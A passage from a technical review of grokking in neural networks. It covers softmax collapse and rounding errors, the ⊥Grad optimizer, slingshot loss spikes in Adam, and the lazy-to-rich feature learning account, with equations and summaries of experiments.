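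For plain gradient descent, the vanishing gradient may be a bigger obstacle than rounding. Liu, Cao and colleagues cite an estimate by Lyu and colleagues that grokking under cross-entropy without weight decay would take about 10¹⁰⁰ steps of gradient descent. On that estimate, removing rounding errors would let such networks generalize in principle, but not in a practical number of steps. Adam largely avoids the problem because it scales small gradients up, but only until they become as small as ε_Adam. Prieto and colleagues found that setting ε_Adam too large sometimes stopped learning before softmax collapse did.

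Plain gradient descent also runs into a second rounding error. When an update is tiny compared with the weight, subtracting it leaves the weight unchanged. In a network trained on 30% of the addition table, the share of updates lost this way grew as the gradient shrank. This is why Prieto and colleagues could not show grokking with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate.

A cleaner test of the first claim would fix the rounding error without changing the loss function. Barron and colleagues did this with a corrected version of cross-entropy. On another arithmetic task without weight decay, a network trained with it kept learning well past the point where the standard version failed. So rounding does stop some networks that could have gone on learning. On the smallest training sets, it is less clear how much StableMax helps by avoiding collapse and how much by strengthening the gradient.

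### Scaling the logits instead of learning

The second claim begins with the question of why the logits grow so large. In a homogeneous network, multiplying every weight by c multiplies every logit by c^κ, where κ is the number of layers. Networks of simple layers without bias terms have this property. If f(θ) stands for the logits and the network takes a step αθ, straight outward along its own weights, then

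$$f(\theta + \alpha\theta) = (1+\alpha)^{\kappa} f(\theta)$$

With three layers, for example, raising every weight by 1% raises every logit by about 3%. No answer changes, but if the network already gets every training example right, the loss falls. The slope of the loss in this direction is

$$\theta \cdot g = -\kappa\,\Big\langle \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,(z_y - z_k) \Big\rangle$$

where g is the gradient and the angle brackets mean an average over the training set. Every difference in the sum is positive once the network has fitted the data, so the slope is negative and gradient descent always moves partly outward. Before that point, scaling up also makes the wrong answers more confident, which can raise the loss. This fits the timing of the plateau, which begins when the network has fitted its data.

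Transformers and networks with bias terms are not exactly homogeneous, but the last layer is homogeneous in all the models that Prieto and colleagues used, so scaling up that layer alone has the same effect.

The measurements are consistent with this explanation. Soon after the networks fitted their training data, their updates lined up with the direction of their weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the two reached 0.9, where 1 means exactly the same direction. In the transformer, the alignment was strongest in the matrices that embed the input symbols and produce the logits.

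Even at a similarity of 0.9, the part of the update at right angles to the weights has about 44% of the full length, because 0.9² + 0.44² ≈ 1. So the outward motion can't cause a long delay just by using up most of each step. Its side effects probably matter more. As the margins grow, the whole gradient shrinks, including the part that could improve the network's answers. As the weights grow, a step of a given size changes their direction less. Both effects lower the effective learning rate (the size of an update relative to the weights it changes), though Adam offsets the first.

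All of this happens only because the network can fit its training data so easily. Prieto and colleagues made memorization harder by changing the inputs. The usual representation gives each number its own position in a list of 113, and they replaced it with a random 14-bit string for each number. Training and test accuracy then rose together without regularization. This shows that the usual delay between them depends on the representation as well as on the arithmetic. It doesn't favor their explanation over the weight-norm one, though, because harder memorization may also require larger weights. The shorter inputs also cut the number of weights in the first layer from 45,200 to 5,600.

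### An optimizer that cannot scale the weights

If outward motion causes the delay, then removing it should remove the delay. Prieto and colleagues designed an optimizer called ⊥Grad (read "ortho-grad") that uses only the part of the gradient at right angles to the weights:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_\perp, \qquad g_\perp = g - \left(\frac{\theta_t \cdot g}{\theta_t \cdot \theta_t}\right)\theta_t$$

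A small enough step of this kind still lowers the loss unless g_⊥ is zero, because the loss slopes downward along −g_⊥. The same change works with other optimizers. Prieto and colleagues call the stochastic gradient descent version ⊥SGD and the AdamW version ⊥AdamW.

Networks trained with either version generalized without first overfitting, on tasks where networks without weight decay usually make no progress on the test set. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained with ⊥SGD reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations. On modular addition, ⊥Grad also led to faster generalization than the best weight decay setting. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay up to a point, but at λ = 8 the network no longer generalized fully. Even with the best λ, the network overfitted before it grokked, whereas with ⊥Grad, training and test accuracy reached 100% at almost the same time.

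These results are striking, but the optimizer may do more than the formula suggests, and some of the speed could come from larger steps in useful directions. Hedges (2025) reports in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration* that the implementation works on each layer separately and then stretches the remaining gradient back to its original length. If the gradient has a similarity of 0.9 with the weights, this makes the useful part of the step about 2.3 times as long, and the factor grows as the alignment gets closer. Hedges found no significant difference between versions with and without the stretching, but tested them on ordinary photographs, not on a grokking task.

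The stretching also changes where training can end. Hedges proves that the unstretched version converges to a point where only scaling the weights can lower the loss further. He has no such guarantee for the stretched version, but if it converges, it must do so where the full gradient is zero.

### Why weight decay works, on this account

In a homogeneous network, naive loss minimization scales the weights up, and weight decay pulls them in exactly the opposite direction, toward zero. Prieto and colleagues therefore think that the main roles of weight decay in grokking are to limit this scaling and to prevent rounding errors. In their explanation, it doesn't have to favor general solutions over memorized ones, whereas it does in the efficiency argument of Varma and colleagues.

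They explain the delay under weight decay by treating it as a penalty on the squared weights, which is equivalent under plain gradient descent. At first, scaling up reduces the classification loss by more than it increases the penalty, so the network continues to scale. The benefit shrinks as the margins grow, and scaling stops paying when

$$-\,\theta\cdot g = \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

After that, only changes in other directions can lower the total. In their runs, the classification loss first fell while the penalty rose, and later both fell. ⊥Grad skips the first stage, which would explain why it shows no delay.

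The same reasoning offers another possible explanation for why Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. Scaling up adds most to the largest weights, but this penalty pulls equally hard on every weight, so it may be too weak to hold back the large weights that drive the scaling. Neither group tested this against the earlier suggestion that the penalty concentrates the computation in too few neurons.

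Prieto and colleagues do not explain why generalization is sudden. They suggest that the way weight decay changes the effective learning rate might account for it, but they leave this for later work.

### How far this differs from the weight-norm explanation

The two explanations of the delay overlap a great deal. In a homogeneous network, naive loss minimization is growth of the weight norm. Liu and colleagues had already tried something close to ⊥Grad in *Omnigrok*, also on addition modulo 113. They started a transformer at 0.8 times its usual norm and rescaled the weights to that norm after every step, and training and test accuracy improved almost together. For small steps, this rescaling is nearly equivalent to ⊥Grad, which removes the outward motion before the step.

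Liu and colleagues think the network in the *Omnigrok* experiment generalized quickly because good solutions have small norms. Prieto and colleagues think it did so because its updates could not go toward increasing the norm. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, since it both lowered the norm and held it there.

Later experiments count against the simplest form of each view. When Truong and colleagues held the norm fixed, their networks took exponentially longer to grok at larger norms. If growth of the norm were the whole cause of the delay, fixing the norm at any value should have removed it. The StableMax networks grokked while their norm rose, so a falling norm isn't necessary for grokking.

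⊥Grad itself also counts against a falling norm. Mai (2026), in *Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics*, points out that a step at right angles to the weights obeys Pythagoras' theorem:

$$\lVert\theta - \eta g_\perp\rVert^2 = \lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \eta^2\lVert g_\perp\rVert^2$$

The weight norm can therefore never fall under the update rule as Prieto and colleagues define it, and it rises only slightly when steps are small. This may not hold for ⊥AdamW, because Adam divides each component of the gradient by a different number, which changes the gradient's direction.

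Logit size may matter more directly than weight size, which would reconcile these results. Larger weights usually produce larger logits and a weaker gradient, but a network can also increase its logits at a fixed total norm, for instance by moving weight into its last layer. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) argues this for networks trained with cross-entropy and treats softmax collapse as the extreme case.

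Experiments on the geometry of transformers provide similar evidence. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), fixing the length of the signals inside a transformer greatly shortened the delay, but training was stable only when the output layer was also normalized, because cross-entropy could otherwise still increase the logits. The cause is hard to isolate in such experiments. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) reports that all ten runs with fixed-length signals generalized and none of the ten runs without normalization did, but the two groups also differed in the size of the signal that reached the output layer.

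Some failures to generalize probably have nothing to do with the softmax. Mean squared error doesn't use a softmax, so softmax collapse can't occur, and each output has a definite target, so a network gains nothing by scaling its outputs past it. Prieto and colleagues use this to explain why shallow networks trained on squared error can grok without regularization. Lazy training is the usual explanation for the delay in those networks. But networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize when Prieto and colleagues trained them in the same settings. If collapse and naive loss minimization were the only obstacles, these deeper networks should have grokked too.

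## Loss spikes in adaptive optimizers

Some networks grok without weight decay, so something else must move them away from memorization. One candidate is an instability in Adam. Long after a network has fitted its training data, Adam sometimes takes a few very large steps that briefly ruin the fit, and the network recovers with different weights. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) found these loss spikes when they repeated Power and colleagues' division experiment without weight decay. They reported that grokking without regularization happened almost exclusively when the spikes began.

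Two papers from 2026 trace the spikes to softmax collapse, the rounding error that makes the loss exactly zero. If that is right, the spikes are a numerical artifact, and researchers can remove them to test whether grokking still happens without them.

### The slingshot cycle

Thilak and colleagues, a group at Apple, trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 parameters. It fitted its half of the division table near step 300 and, like the original network, began to generalize only after 100,000 steps. They also tracked the norm of the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits. After the fit, training went through a repeating cycle:

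1. The last-layer norm grows quickly while the training loss stays near zero.
2. The training loss spikes, and the network gets some training examples wrong again.
3. The norm levels off while the loss fluctuates, and later the growth resumes.

They called this cycle the slingshot. They also measured how much the features, meaning the output of each layer, changed from one step to the next. The features hardly changed while the norm was growing, changed rapidly at the spike, and kept changing while the norm plateaued. Test accuracy usually jumped at the same moments, which suggests that the spikes let the network build the features it needs to generalize.

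Slingshots also occur outside arithmetic tasks. Thilak and colleagues saw them on small sets of photographs and in several kinds of network, including a six-layer linear one. They appeared with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, an older method that also divides each gradient by its recent size. They did not appear with plain gradient descent or with Adagrad, which divides by a sum over all past gradients, so its steps can't grow back.

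### Runs without spikes

Thilak and colleagues raised ε_Adam, the constant in Adam's denominator, to suppress the slingshots. On the division task, smaller values gave more slingshots and earlier grokking, and only runs with slingshots grokked. At the largest value, 10⁻⁵, the network had not generalized after 500,000 updates. The pattern was similar on other arithmetic tasks, although some runs had slingshots but did not grok.

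This evidence is weaker than it looks, because raising ε_Adam also shrinks every late step. With a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸, Adam takes half of a full-sized step if ε_Adam is 10⁻⁸, but about a thousandth of one if ε_Adam is 10⁻⁵. The network may have failed to generalize because its weights had almost stopped changing. The comparison with stochastic gradient descent, which produced neither slingshots nor grokking in 1.5 million steps, has the same problem, because its steps also become tiny once the gradient does.

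### The curvature hypothesis

Thilak and colleagues suggested that the weights grow until they reach a region where the loss curves too sharply for Adam's step size, which then flings them somewhere else. They supported this with a simple model. Take one parameter at distance e from the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, so that its gradient is he. A version of Adam without moving averages then gives

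$$e_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{\eta h}{|h e_t| + \varepsilon_{\text{Adam}}}\right)e_t$$

The distance shrinks as long as the fraction stays below 2. The fraction is largest near the minimum, where the gradient vanishes, so training is guaranteed to be stable when

$$h < \frac{2\,\varepsilon_{\text{Adam}}}{\eta}$$

Plain gradient descent is stable when h < 2/η. With η = 0.001 and ε_Adam = 10⁻⁸, the limit on h is 2,000 for gradient descent and 0.00002 for Adam. Increasing ε_Adam to 10⁻⁵ raises Adam's limit a thousandfold, which would explain why the slingshots disappeared.

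Thilak and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss in the direction of each update. On the addition, subtraction, multiplication and division tasks, this curvature peaked briefly whenever the norm stopped growing. This fits the hypothesis, but a large step with some other cause could also move the network through a sharply curved region. They said they had no satisfactory theory of the slingshot.

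### How a rounding error becomes a spike

Liu, Cao and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, which starts with softmax collapse. The gradients on an example's logits normally sum to zero, but after collapse only the gradients on the wrong logits remain, so the sum is q, the total probability on the wrong classes.

This small imbalance affects the last layer. That layer has one row of weights W_k for each class, and the gradient on the row is the gradient on the logit times the feature vector h. Let W̄ be the average of the K rows and h̄ the average feature vector. Normally W̄ does not move, because the gradients cancel. After collapse, each step of gradient descent changes both averages:

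$$\Delta\bar W = -\frac{\eta q}{K}\,\bar h, \qquad \Delta\bar h = -\eta q\,\bar W$$

Each average pushes the other in the opposite direction to itself. Once they point in opposite directions, every push makes them longer, and both grow in proportion to

$$\left(1+\frac{\eta q}{\sqrt K}\right)^t$$

Liu, Cao and colleagues call this feedback loop numerical feature inflation. Their proof assumes that the features of each class have clustered around one point, that q changes slowly, and that gradient descent can move the features directly.

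With ordinary gradient descent, the loop would be too slow to matter. If q = 10⁻⁷, η = 0.001 and there are 97 classes, the averages grow by about one part in 10¹¹ per step. But Adam magnifies tiny gradients by up to 1/ε_Adam, or 10⁸ at the usual setting. The averages could then grow by up to about 0.1% per step, enough to double about every 700 steps.

This growth does not change the network's answers at first, because it lowers all the logits together. But examples with more probability on the wrong classes drift faster, so examples of the same class spread apart. Eventually the logit margins of a few examples fall back below the rounding threshold, and the gradients on their correct logits return. Adam's running averages still reflect much smaller gradients, so it takes an oversized step and the loss spikes.

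Liu, Cao and colleagues estimate the size of this step for β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 and η = 0.001. Before the spike, the typical gradient was about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A returning gradient is at least 2⁻²³, or 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, because anything smaller would have been lost to rounding. Adam's two averages become

$$m = 0.9\,(3\times10^{-9}) + 0.1\,(1.19\times10^{-7}) \approx 1.5\times10^{-8}$$

$$\sqrt v = \sqrt{0.95\,(3\times10^{-9})^2 + 0.05\,(1.19\times10^{-7})^2} \approx 2.7\times10^{-8}$$

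and the step is

$$10^{-3}\times\frac{1.5\times10^{-8}}{2.7\times10^{-8}+10^{-8}} \approx 4\times10^{-4}$$

The measured updates in the last layer are consistent with this. They averaged about 10⁻⁵ before the spike and formed two sharp peaks at ±4 × 10⁻⁴ when the spike occurred.

The agreement is weaker evidence about rounding than it seems, because the step is close to η(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), here 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, whenever a gradient suddenly becomes much larger than both its recent values and ε_Adam, whatever caused the jump. The calculation also explains the large step better than the small ones before it. A steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ would give steps of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, over twenty times the measured average.

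### Testing the rounding explanation

The direct tests are more convincing. When Liu, Cao and colleagues computed only the loss in float64 and left the weights in float32, the slingshots disappeared. They also disappeared when the researchers made the logit gradients sum to zero again by subtracting their average from each one. In a third test, the researchers switched from Adam to plain gradient descent once the loss was exactly zero, with a learning rate of 100,000 to imitate Adam's magnified steps. A spike came at about the same epoch, but unlike Adam, gradient descent never recovered from it. Late spikes therefore need very large steps but not Adam itself.

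The zero-sum test does not isolate the feedback loop, because the subtraction also restores a nonzero gradient to the correct logit. A better test adds batch normalization just before the last layer, which subtracts the average feature vector and so breaks the loop without correcting the loss. Training then stayed at exactly zero loss with no spikes, so softmax collapse alone is not enough to cause a slingshot.

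Liu, Cao and colleagues trained four kinds of network five times each on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labeled photographs, and all 20 runs had spikes. A fifth design, ResNet18, had none. Its probability on the wrong classes, q, kept falling quickly, whereas in the others it fell slowly or stalled. This matters because the feedback loop grows exponentially only if q stays steady. If q falls in proportion to 1/t, the growth is only polynomial.

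Training on small random batches can also hide the problem. In one network with batches of 256 images, about half the examples had collapsed after a million steps, but the others still supplied enough gradient to keep Adam's averages from shrinking too far. The loss did not spike, but the features and logits still grew abnormally fast.

Liu, Cao and colleagues also argue against the curvature hypothesis. They prove that, under mild conditions on the network, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss goes to zero as the probability the network assigns to the correct answers approaches one. This does not show whether the hypothesis holds for Adam, because Adam's stability depends on the curvature divided by the recent size of the gradient, and both shrink together.

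Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, show how Adam can become unstable without rounding error. While gradients are small, its average of squared gradients decays, so its effective steps grow until they pass the stability limit. The loss then spikes, and the large gradients shrink the steps again. They reproduced such cycles without a softmax, using a single parameter x and a loss proportional to |x|ⁿ with n above 2. In a transformer trained on modular division, they found that the loss had steep walls around a flat bottom about as wide as one typical update, so Adam could hit a wall even though the curvature at the bottom was tiny.

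Given these results, training probably has more than one kind of late spike. Just before one spike in the division transformer, the wrong answers that mattered most to the loss were about 17 logits below the correct one. That gap is close to where float32 rounding begins, so both mechanisms may have contributed. Liu, Cao and colleagues also saw two kinds of spike in a single narrow network. Switching to float64 removed the late spikes but not the early ones, which occurred while the curvature was still large.

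### The corrected loss and the equilibrium margin

The corrected cross-entropy from Barron and colleagues at Google DeepMind removes the rounding error. It computes the logit margin m from the wrong logits alone, then uses a standard library function to compute log(1 + e^(−m)) without adding the tiny e^(−m) to 1. The gradient on the correct logit equals minus the sum of the gradients on the other logits, so the gradients always sum to zero. In float32, the corrected loss works up to a margin of about 88.

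With the rounding error gone, Barron and colleagues could see where the margin settles under AdamW. When a weight θ stops changing, Adam's step and weight decay must cancel:

$$\frac{g}{|g|+\varepsilon_{\text{Adam}}} + \lambda\theta = 0$$

As long as the gradient g is much larger than ε_Adam, the fraction has a size of about 1, and the margin can keep growing. Once g is much smaller, the fraction is roughly g/ε_Adam, and the balance requires |g| ≈ ε_Adam λ|θ|. The gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(−m). Ignoring the remaining factors, which shift the margin only by their logarithm, the margin settles at

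$$m^* \approx \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{Adam}}}$$

At the default ε_Adam of 10⁻⁸, this equilibrium margin is 18.4, slightly above the float32 threshold of 16.6. At 10⁻⁷ it is 16.1, slightly below the threshold, and Barron and colleagues report that ordinary cross-entropy then settles without spikes. With weight decay, slingshots therefore depend on ε_Adam, which most people never change. Without weight decay, nothing balances Adam's step, and the margin keeps rising.

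The same reasoning helps explain the results of Thilak and colleagues' ε_Adam sweep, even though they used no weight decay. With ε_Adam at 10⁻⁵, Adam's steps begin to shrink at a margin of about 11.5, so the margin would take much longer to reach 16.6 and start a slingshot.

Barron and colleagues tested the formula on addition modulo 31 with λ = 1. The table gives their float32 results.

| ε_Adam | Predicted margin | Margin with corrected loss | Test accuracy, corrected loss | Test accuracy, ordinary loss | Test accuracy, zero-sum subtraction |
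|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 17.9 | 100.0% | 94.3% | 97.9% |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 27.4 | 99.6% | 96.4% | 48.9% |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.8 | 36.8 | 99.0% | 96.5% | 49.3% |

The last column shows that removing spikes does not necessarily restore learning. After collapse, subtracting the average gives the correct logit only 1/K of the gradient it should have, where K is the number of classes. That is a third for the logits 9, −9 and −9, and about 3% with 31 classes. In these runs the subtraction prevented slingshots, but at small values of ε_Adam the networks got only about half the test examples right.

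### What brings the gradients back

The two 2026 papers agree that collapse starts the slingshot and that Adam's oversized step ends the quiet period, but they differ on what happens in between. Liu, Cao and colleagues say the feedback loop between the two averages pushes some examples back below the rounding threshold. Barron and colleagues say this can result from either weight decay, which shrinks the weights and therefore the margins, or the remaining updates to the wrong logits.

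A blog post called *the slingshot helps with learning* describes a clear case of the weight-decay route. The example is a small network trained with hinge loss to find the parity of three bits among 40. Hinge loss is exactly zero once every margin is large enough, which leaves no gradient, so only weight decay moves the weights. They shrink until some example's margin is too small and its gradient returns. By then Adam's average of squared gradients has decayed, and at the usual settings the step is about three times the normal size. The step also points outward, since it has to undo the shrinking. The post reports slingshots with Adam only when weight decay was separate from the gradient, as in AdamW.

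Weight decay can't be the only cause of slingshots, because Thilak and colleagues and Liu, Cao and colleagues both saw them without it. The batch normalization test suggests that the feedback loop matters in those runs. Liu, Cao and colleagues expect weight decay to prevent slingshots by keeping the margins small, but Barron and colleagues found repeated slingshots at λ = 1. The equilibrium margin may explain the difference, since weight decay prevents collapse only when ε_Adam is large enough to keep that margin below the threshold.

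### Do spikes help generalization?

The evidence that loss spikes help networks generalize is mostly their timing. On modular division, Liu, Cao and colleagues saw test accuracy jump with each spike until it reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. They suggest that each spike knocks the network out of its current solution and gives it another chance to find one that generalizes.

*The slingshot helps with learning* reports parity experiments over 100 runs trained with cross-entropy. The logarithm of the test loss changed by a median of −0.44 across a slingshot and −0.04 over an equally long stretch without one. Random jumps of the same size gave −0.37, which was not significantly different from the result for slingshots, so the size of the jump may matter more than its direction. The networks did have weight decay, but only at AdamW's weak default setting.

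Other evidence suggests that controlling the weights directly works better than relying on spikes. When Thilak and colleagues added weight decay while training a network on division, it generalized much sooner and without a clear slingshot cycle, although the loss was still unstable. Fixing the lengths of the features and weights in the last layer also gave good generalization, and training was stable with the right scale for the logits. They concluded that keeping the norm from growing uncontrollably may matter most, and that slingshots are just one way to do it.

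In *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability*, Itin (2026) tested whether smaller spikes delay grokking by training the addition network of Nanda and colleagues with five variants of AdamW, three times each. With weight decay, all 15 runs grokked after 11,400 to 21,900 steps. Two of the variants limited large steps and cut the typical largest spike about fourfold, but did not significantly delay grokking. Runs with larger spikes before grokking tended to grok later, although a longer wait also leaves more time for a large spike. Without weight decay, some runs had enormous spikes but none of the 15 grokked within 50,000 steps, so spikes were not enough to cause grokking with this little training data.

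Barron and colleagues removed the spikes completely. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay and the default ε_Adam, their network grokked faster with the corrected loss in all five pairs of runs. Its final test accuracy was 100%, compared with an average of 94% under ordinary cross-entropy.

Without weight decay, one spike did much more damage. On a² + b² modulo 97, ordinary cross-entropy and the corrected loss gave almost the same results until test accuracy reached 61%. Around step 1,250, ordinary cross-entropy hit the rounding threshold, and a spike cut test accuracy to 23%. With the corrected loss, accuracy kept rising to 85%. A similar spike on a³ + b cut accuracy from 60% to 21%. These runs used an ε_Adam of 10⁻¹⁶, far below the default, which lets Adam magnify tiny gradients much more, so spikes at ordinary settings may do less harm.

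Grokking also occurs under plain gradient descent, where slingshots do not, so spikes can't be necessary in general. They seem to help some networks and hurt others, and Barron and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on LayerNorm, a component of many transformers that rescales the signal to a standard size. If LayerNorm comes just before the output layer, enlarging the earlier weights lowers the effective learning rate without changing the logits. A spike that enlarges those weights can therefore help a network settle into a solution.

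When weight decay already controls the norm, a spike only interrupts learning. Without either weight decay or LayerNorm, larger weights change the logits directly, and the spike can ruin the solution. This would explain why spikes looked helpful in the transformers that Thilak and colleagues trained but harmful in the comparisons by Barron and colleagues. However, the networks in those comparisons had no LayerNorm, so the claim that spikes help by lowering the effective learning rate still needs a test. One test would be to train a LayerNorm network with the corrected loss and no weight decay. If the claim is right, removing the spikes should slow generalization, and lowering the learning rate by hand should bring it back to its earlier speed.

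## Late feature learning in neural networks

Some networks grok under plain gradient descent with no weight decay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar and colleagues propose that such a network first fits its training data with the features it had at initialization. Features are the internal quantities a network computes from an input. On some tasks the initial features generalize badly, and test performance improves only after training has changed them. The early stage is called the lazy regime, and the later one the rich regime.

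### Lazy training and the neural tangent kernel

In the lazy regime, the parameters θ stay so close to their starting values θ₀ that a linear approximation describes the network's output f well:

$$f(\theta,x) \approx f(\theta_0,x) + \nabla f(\theta_0,x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Here ∇f(θ₀, x) lists how fast the output for input x changes with each parameter. While the approximation holds, these rates act as fixed features, and training changes only how much each one contributes to the output. The output can still be a complicated function of x.

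The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how similar two inputs are according to these features:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(\theta_0,x)\cdot\nabla f(\theta_0,x')$$

If the output for x′ is too high by r, a step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the output for x in proportion to −ηrK(x, x′), where η is the learning rate and K is the kernel. Correcting the output for one input therefore also shifts the outputs for inputs that are similar under the kernel. A lazy network trained on squared error learns the same function as kernel regression, which predicts from similarities to the training examples.

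The initial kernel of a wide fully connected network is poorly suited to modular addition. When each number has its own position in the input, the kernel's value for two pairs depends only on how many numbers they have in common. The pairs (3, 5) and (4, 4) have the same sum but no number in common, so the kernel treats them as no more alike than (3, 5) and (7, 9), and learning 3 + 5 is no particular help with 4 + 4.

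Kumar and colleagues list four ways to make a network lazy: make it wider, start with larger weights, divide the labels by a large number, or multiply the output by a large scale α. In each case the network can fit its data with only a small relative change to its weights. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show how the four are related, using a linear network with one input, p hidden units and a target Sx:

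$$f(x) = \frac{x}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{p} a_i b_i, \qquad \Sigma_0 = \frac{1}{2Z}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\big(a_i(0)^2+b_i(0)^2\big)$$

Training is lazy when the ratio Σ₀/S is large. Larger starting weights raise Σ₀, smaller labels lower S, and a larger output scale means a smaller Z. Z is usually set to √p, where p is the number of hidden units. With that choice, Σ₀ is √p if all the weights start at 1 or −1, so a network with 10,000 hidden units has ten times the ratio of one with 100.

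### A network that has to find one direction

To study the move from lazy to rich training, Kumar and colleagues chose a task where feature learning saves a lot of data. Each input x consists of D random numbers with variance 1/D, and the target depends on only one direction β:

$$y(x) = \tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2$$

The network has N hidden units with weights w_i and a fixed last layer:

$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(w_i\cdot x), \qquad \phi(h) = h + \frac{\rho}{2}h^2$$

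The output scale α controls how lazy the network is, and ρ (written ε in the paper, but unrelated to ε_Adam) controls how much the hidden units respond to squares. Training the last layer too gave the same behavior.

Two averages over the hidden units are enough to determine the whole function:

$$\bar w = \frac1N\sum_i w_i, \qquad M = \frac1N\sum_i w_i w_i^\top, \qquad f(x) = \alpha\,\bar w\cdot x + \frac{\alpha\rho}{2}\,x^\top M x$$

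The target has no linear part, so the network is perfect when w̄ = 0 and M = ββᵀ/(αρ).

The amount of data a network needs depends on whether its features can change. With D = 100, a general quadratic function has 5,050 coefficients, while β has only 100. A lazy network must learn the coefficients more or less separately, which takes on the order of D² examples. A network that can turn its hidden units toward β needs only on the order of D examples.

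The kernel leads to the same estimate. In a wide network at initialization, w̄ is 0 and M is the identity matrix, so, up to a constant factor,

$$K(x,x') = x\cdot x' + \rho^2(x\cdot x')^2$$

Its eigenvalues, which set how fast lazy training learns each kind of function, are 1/D for linear functions and 2ρ²/D² for nearly all quadratic ones. Kernel regression needs roughly one example per inverse eigenvalue, or D²/(2ρ²). (The paper's main text has ρ instead of ρ² here, but the derivation in its appendix gives ρ².)

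With between D and D² examples, the lazy fit generalizes badly, although the network could learn a better solution. If the features change late, the network groks. In one set of runs, the network failed to generalize with 50 examples, grokked with 120, and generalized without the delay with 500.

The expected test loss splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{test loss} = \underbrace{\frac14\left(\frac{\lVert\beta\rVert^2-\alpha\rho\,\mathrm{Tr}\,M}{D}\right)^2}_{\text{wrong size}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{2D^2}\big\lVert\alpha\rho M-\beta\beta^\top\big\rVert_F^2}_{\text{wrong direction}} + \underbrace{\frac{\alpha^2}{D}\lVert\bar w\rVert^2}_{\text{linear part}}$$

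Tr M is the sum of the diagonal entries of M, and the subscript F denotes the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In a run that grokked, the test loss first rose because of the linear part. The initial kernel strongly favors linear functions, which help fit a small training set even though the target has no linear part. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the hidden units began to align with β and the linear part shrank, so the test loss fell. The weight norm rose during training.

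### Why the network stops being lazy

A network that fitted its training data perfectly while lazy would have no gradient left and would stay where it was. The explanation therefore needs some training error to survive the early fit. It also needs a reason for the linear approximation to fail, and Kumar and colleagues find one in how far the weights have to move. To fit the labels without changing the features, the distance is roughly

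$$\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2 \approx \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\,y^\top K^{-1}y = \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\sum_j\frac{y_j^2}{\Lambda_j}$$

where K is the kernel before scaling by α, Λ_j is its j-th eigenvalue on the training set, and y_j is the part of the labels along the matching eigenvector. Parts with small eigenvalues are learned slowly and require the most movement. The network quickly fits what its initial features suit, and the rest of the error then pushes the weights so far that the features change. A larger α shortens the distance and keeps the network lazy for longer.

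### Controlling the delay without changing the weight norm

On the polynomial task, raising α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. With a very large α, the network stayed close to the kernel solution and never generalized well. Lowering ρ, which makes the initial features less suited to the task, also lengthened the delay, but it lowered the final test loss because the network had to learn better features.

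For tasks without a parameter like ρ, Kumar and colleagues use a general measure of kernel-task alignment:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{y^\top K_0\,y}{\lVert K_0\rVert_F\,\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

where K₀ is the initial kernel matrix and y the vector of labels. Alignment is high when inputs that the kernel treats as similar have similar labels. If the labels are themselves the j-th eigenvector of K₀, the formula reduces to Λ_j/‖K₀‖_F, so a higher j means lower alignment.

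The eigenvector experiment changed the labels by varying j, while the inputs and the kind of network stayed the same. With j = 1, training and test loss fell together. With j = 70 the network grokked, and with j = 100 it never generalized. Adding enough data removed the delay for every fixed j tested. This experiment is particularly convincing because a large starting norm could not account for the differences between values of j. In a separate test on the polynomial task, mixing a little of the final solution into the starting weights removed the early rise in test loss.

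Kumar and colleagues conclude that large starting weights delay generalization because they make training lazy. This would explain Liu and colleagues' results in *Omnigrok* without assuming that good solutions have small norms. In a two-layer network, multiplying the starting weights by σ multiplies the output by σ², so doubling the weights should have about the same effect as quadrupling α. In Kumar and colleagues' sweeps, σ²α did determine both the relative change in the weights and the final test loss.

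They also repeated the handwritten-digit experiment from *Omnigrok*, keeping the large starting weights but lowering the output scale α. At α = 0.0001 the delay disappeared, so a large norm is not enough to cause a delay. A defender of the weight-norm explanation could reply that lowering α also changes which norm is best for the task, since the same function now needs larger weights.

Kumar and colleagues' results on the student-teacher task look similar but deserve less weight. Changing α removed or exaggerated the delay in accuracy, which counted an answer as correct if its error was below 0.001. But they also show that a single run on this task can appear to grok or not depending on that threshold, while its training and test losses fall together throughout.

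### Modular addition with a rising norm

The clearest counterexample to the claim that grokking requires a falling weight norm is a network that Kumar and colleagues trained on addition modulo 23, which grokked while its weight norm rose. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units. They trained it on 90% of the 529 pairs, using plain gradient descent on squared error without weight decay.

The delay was mild in a run of this kind. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 2,000 epochs, and the network generalized at around 3,000 to 4,000. The training loss was still about 0.06 when training accuracy reached 100%, which left enough error to keep changing the features. The network trained on 90% of the table, so the run is also weak evidence about small training sets, where regularization seems to matter most.

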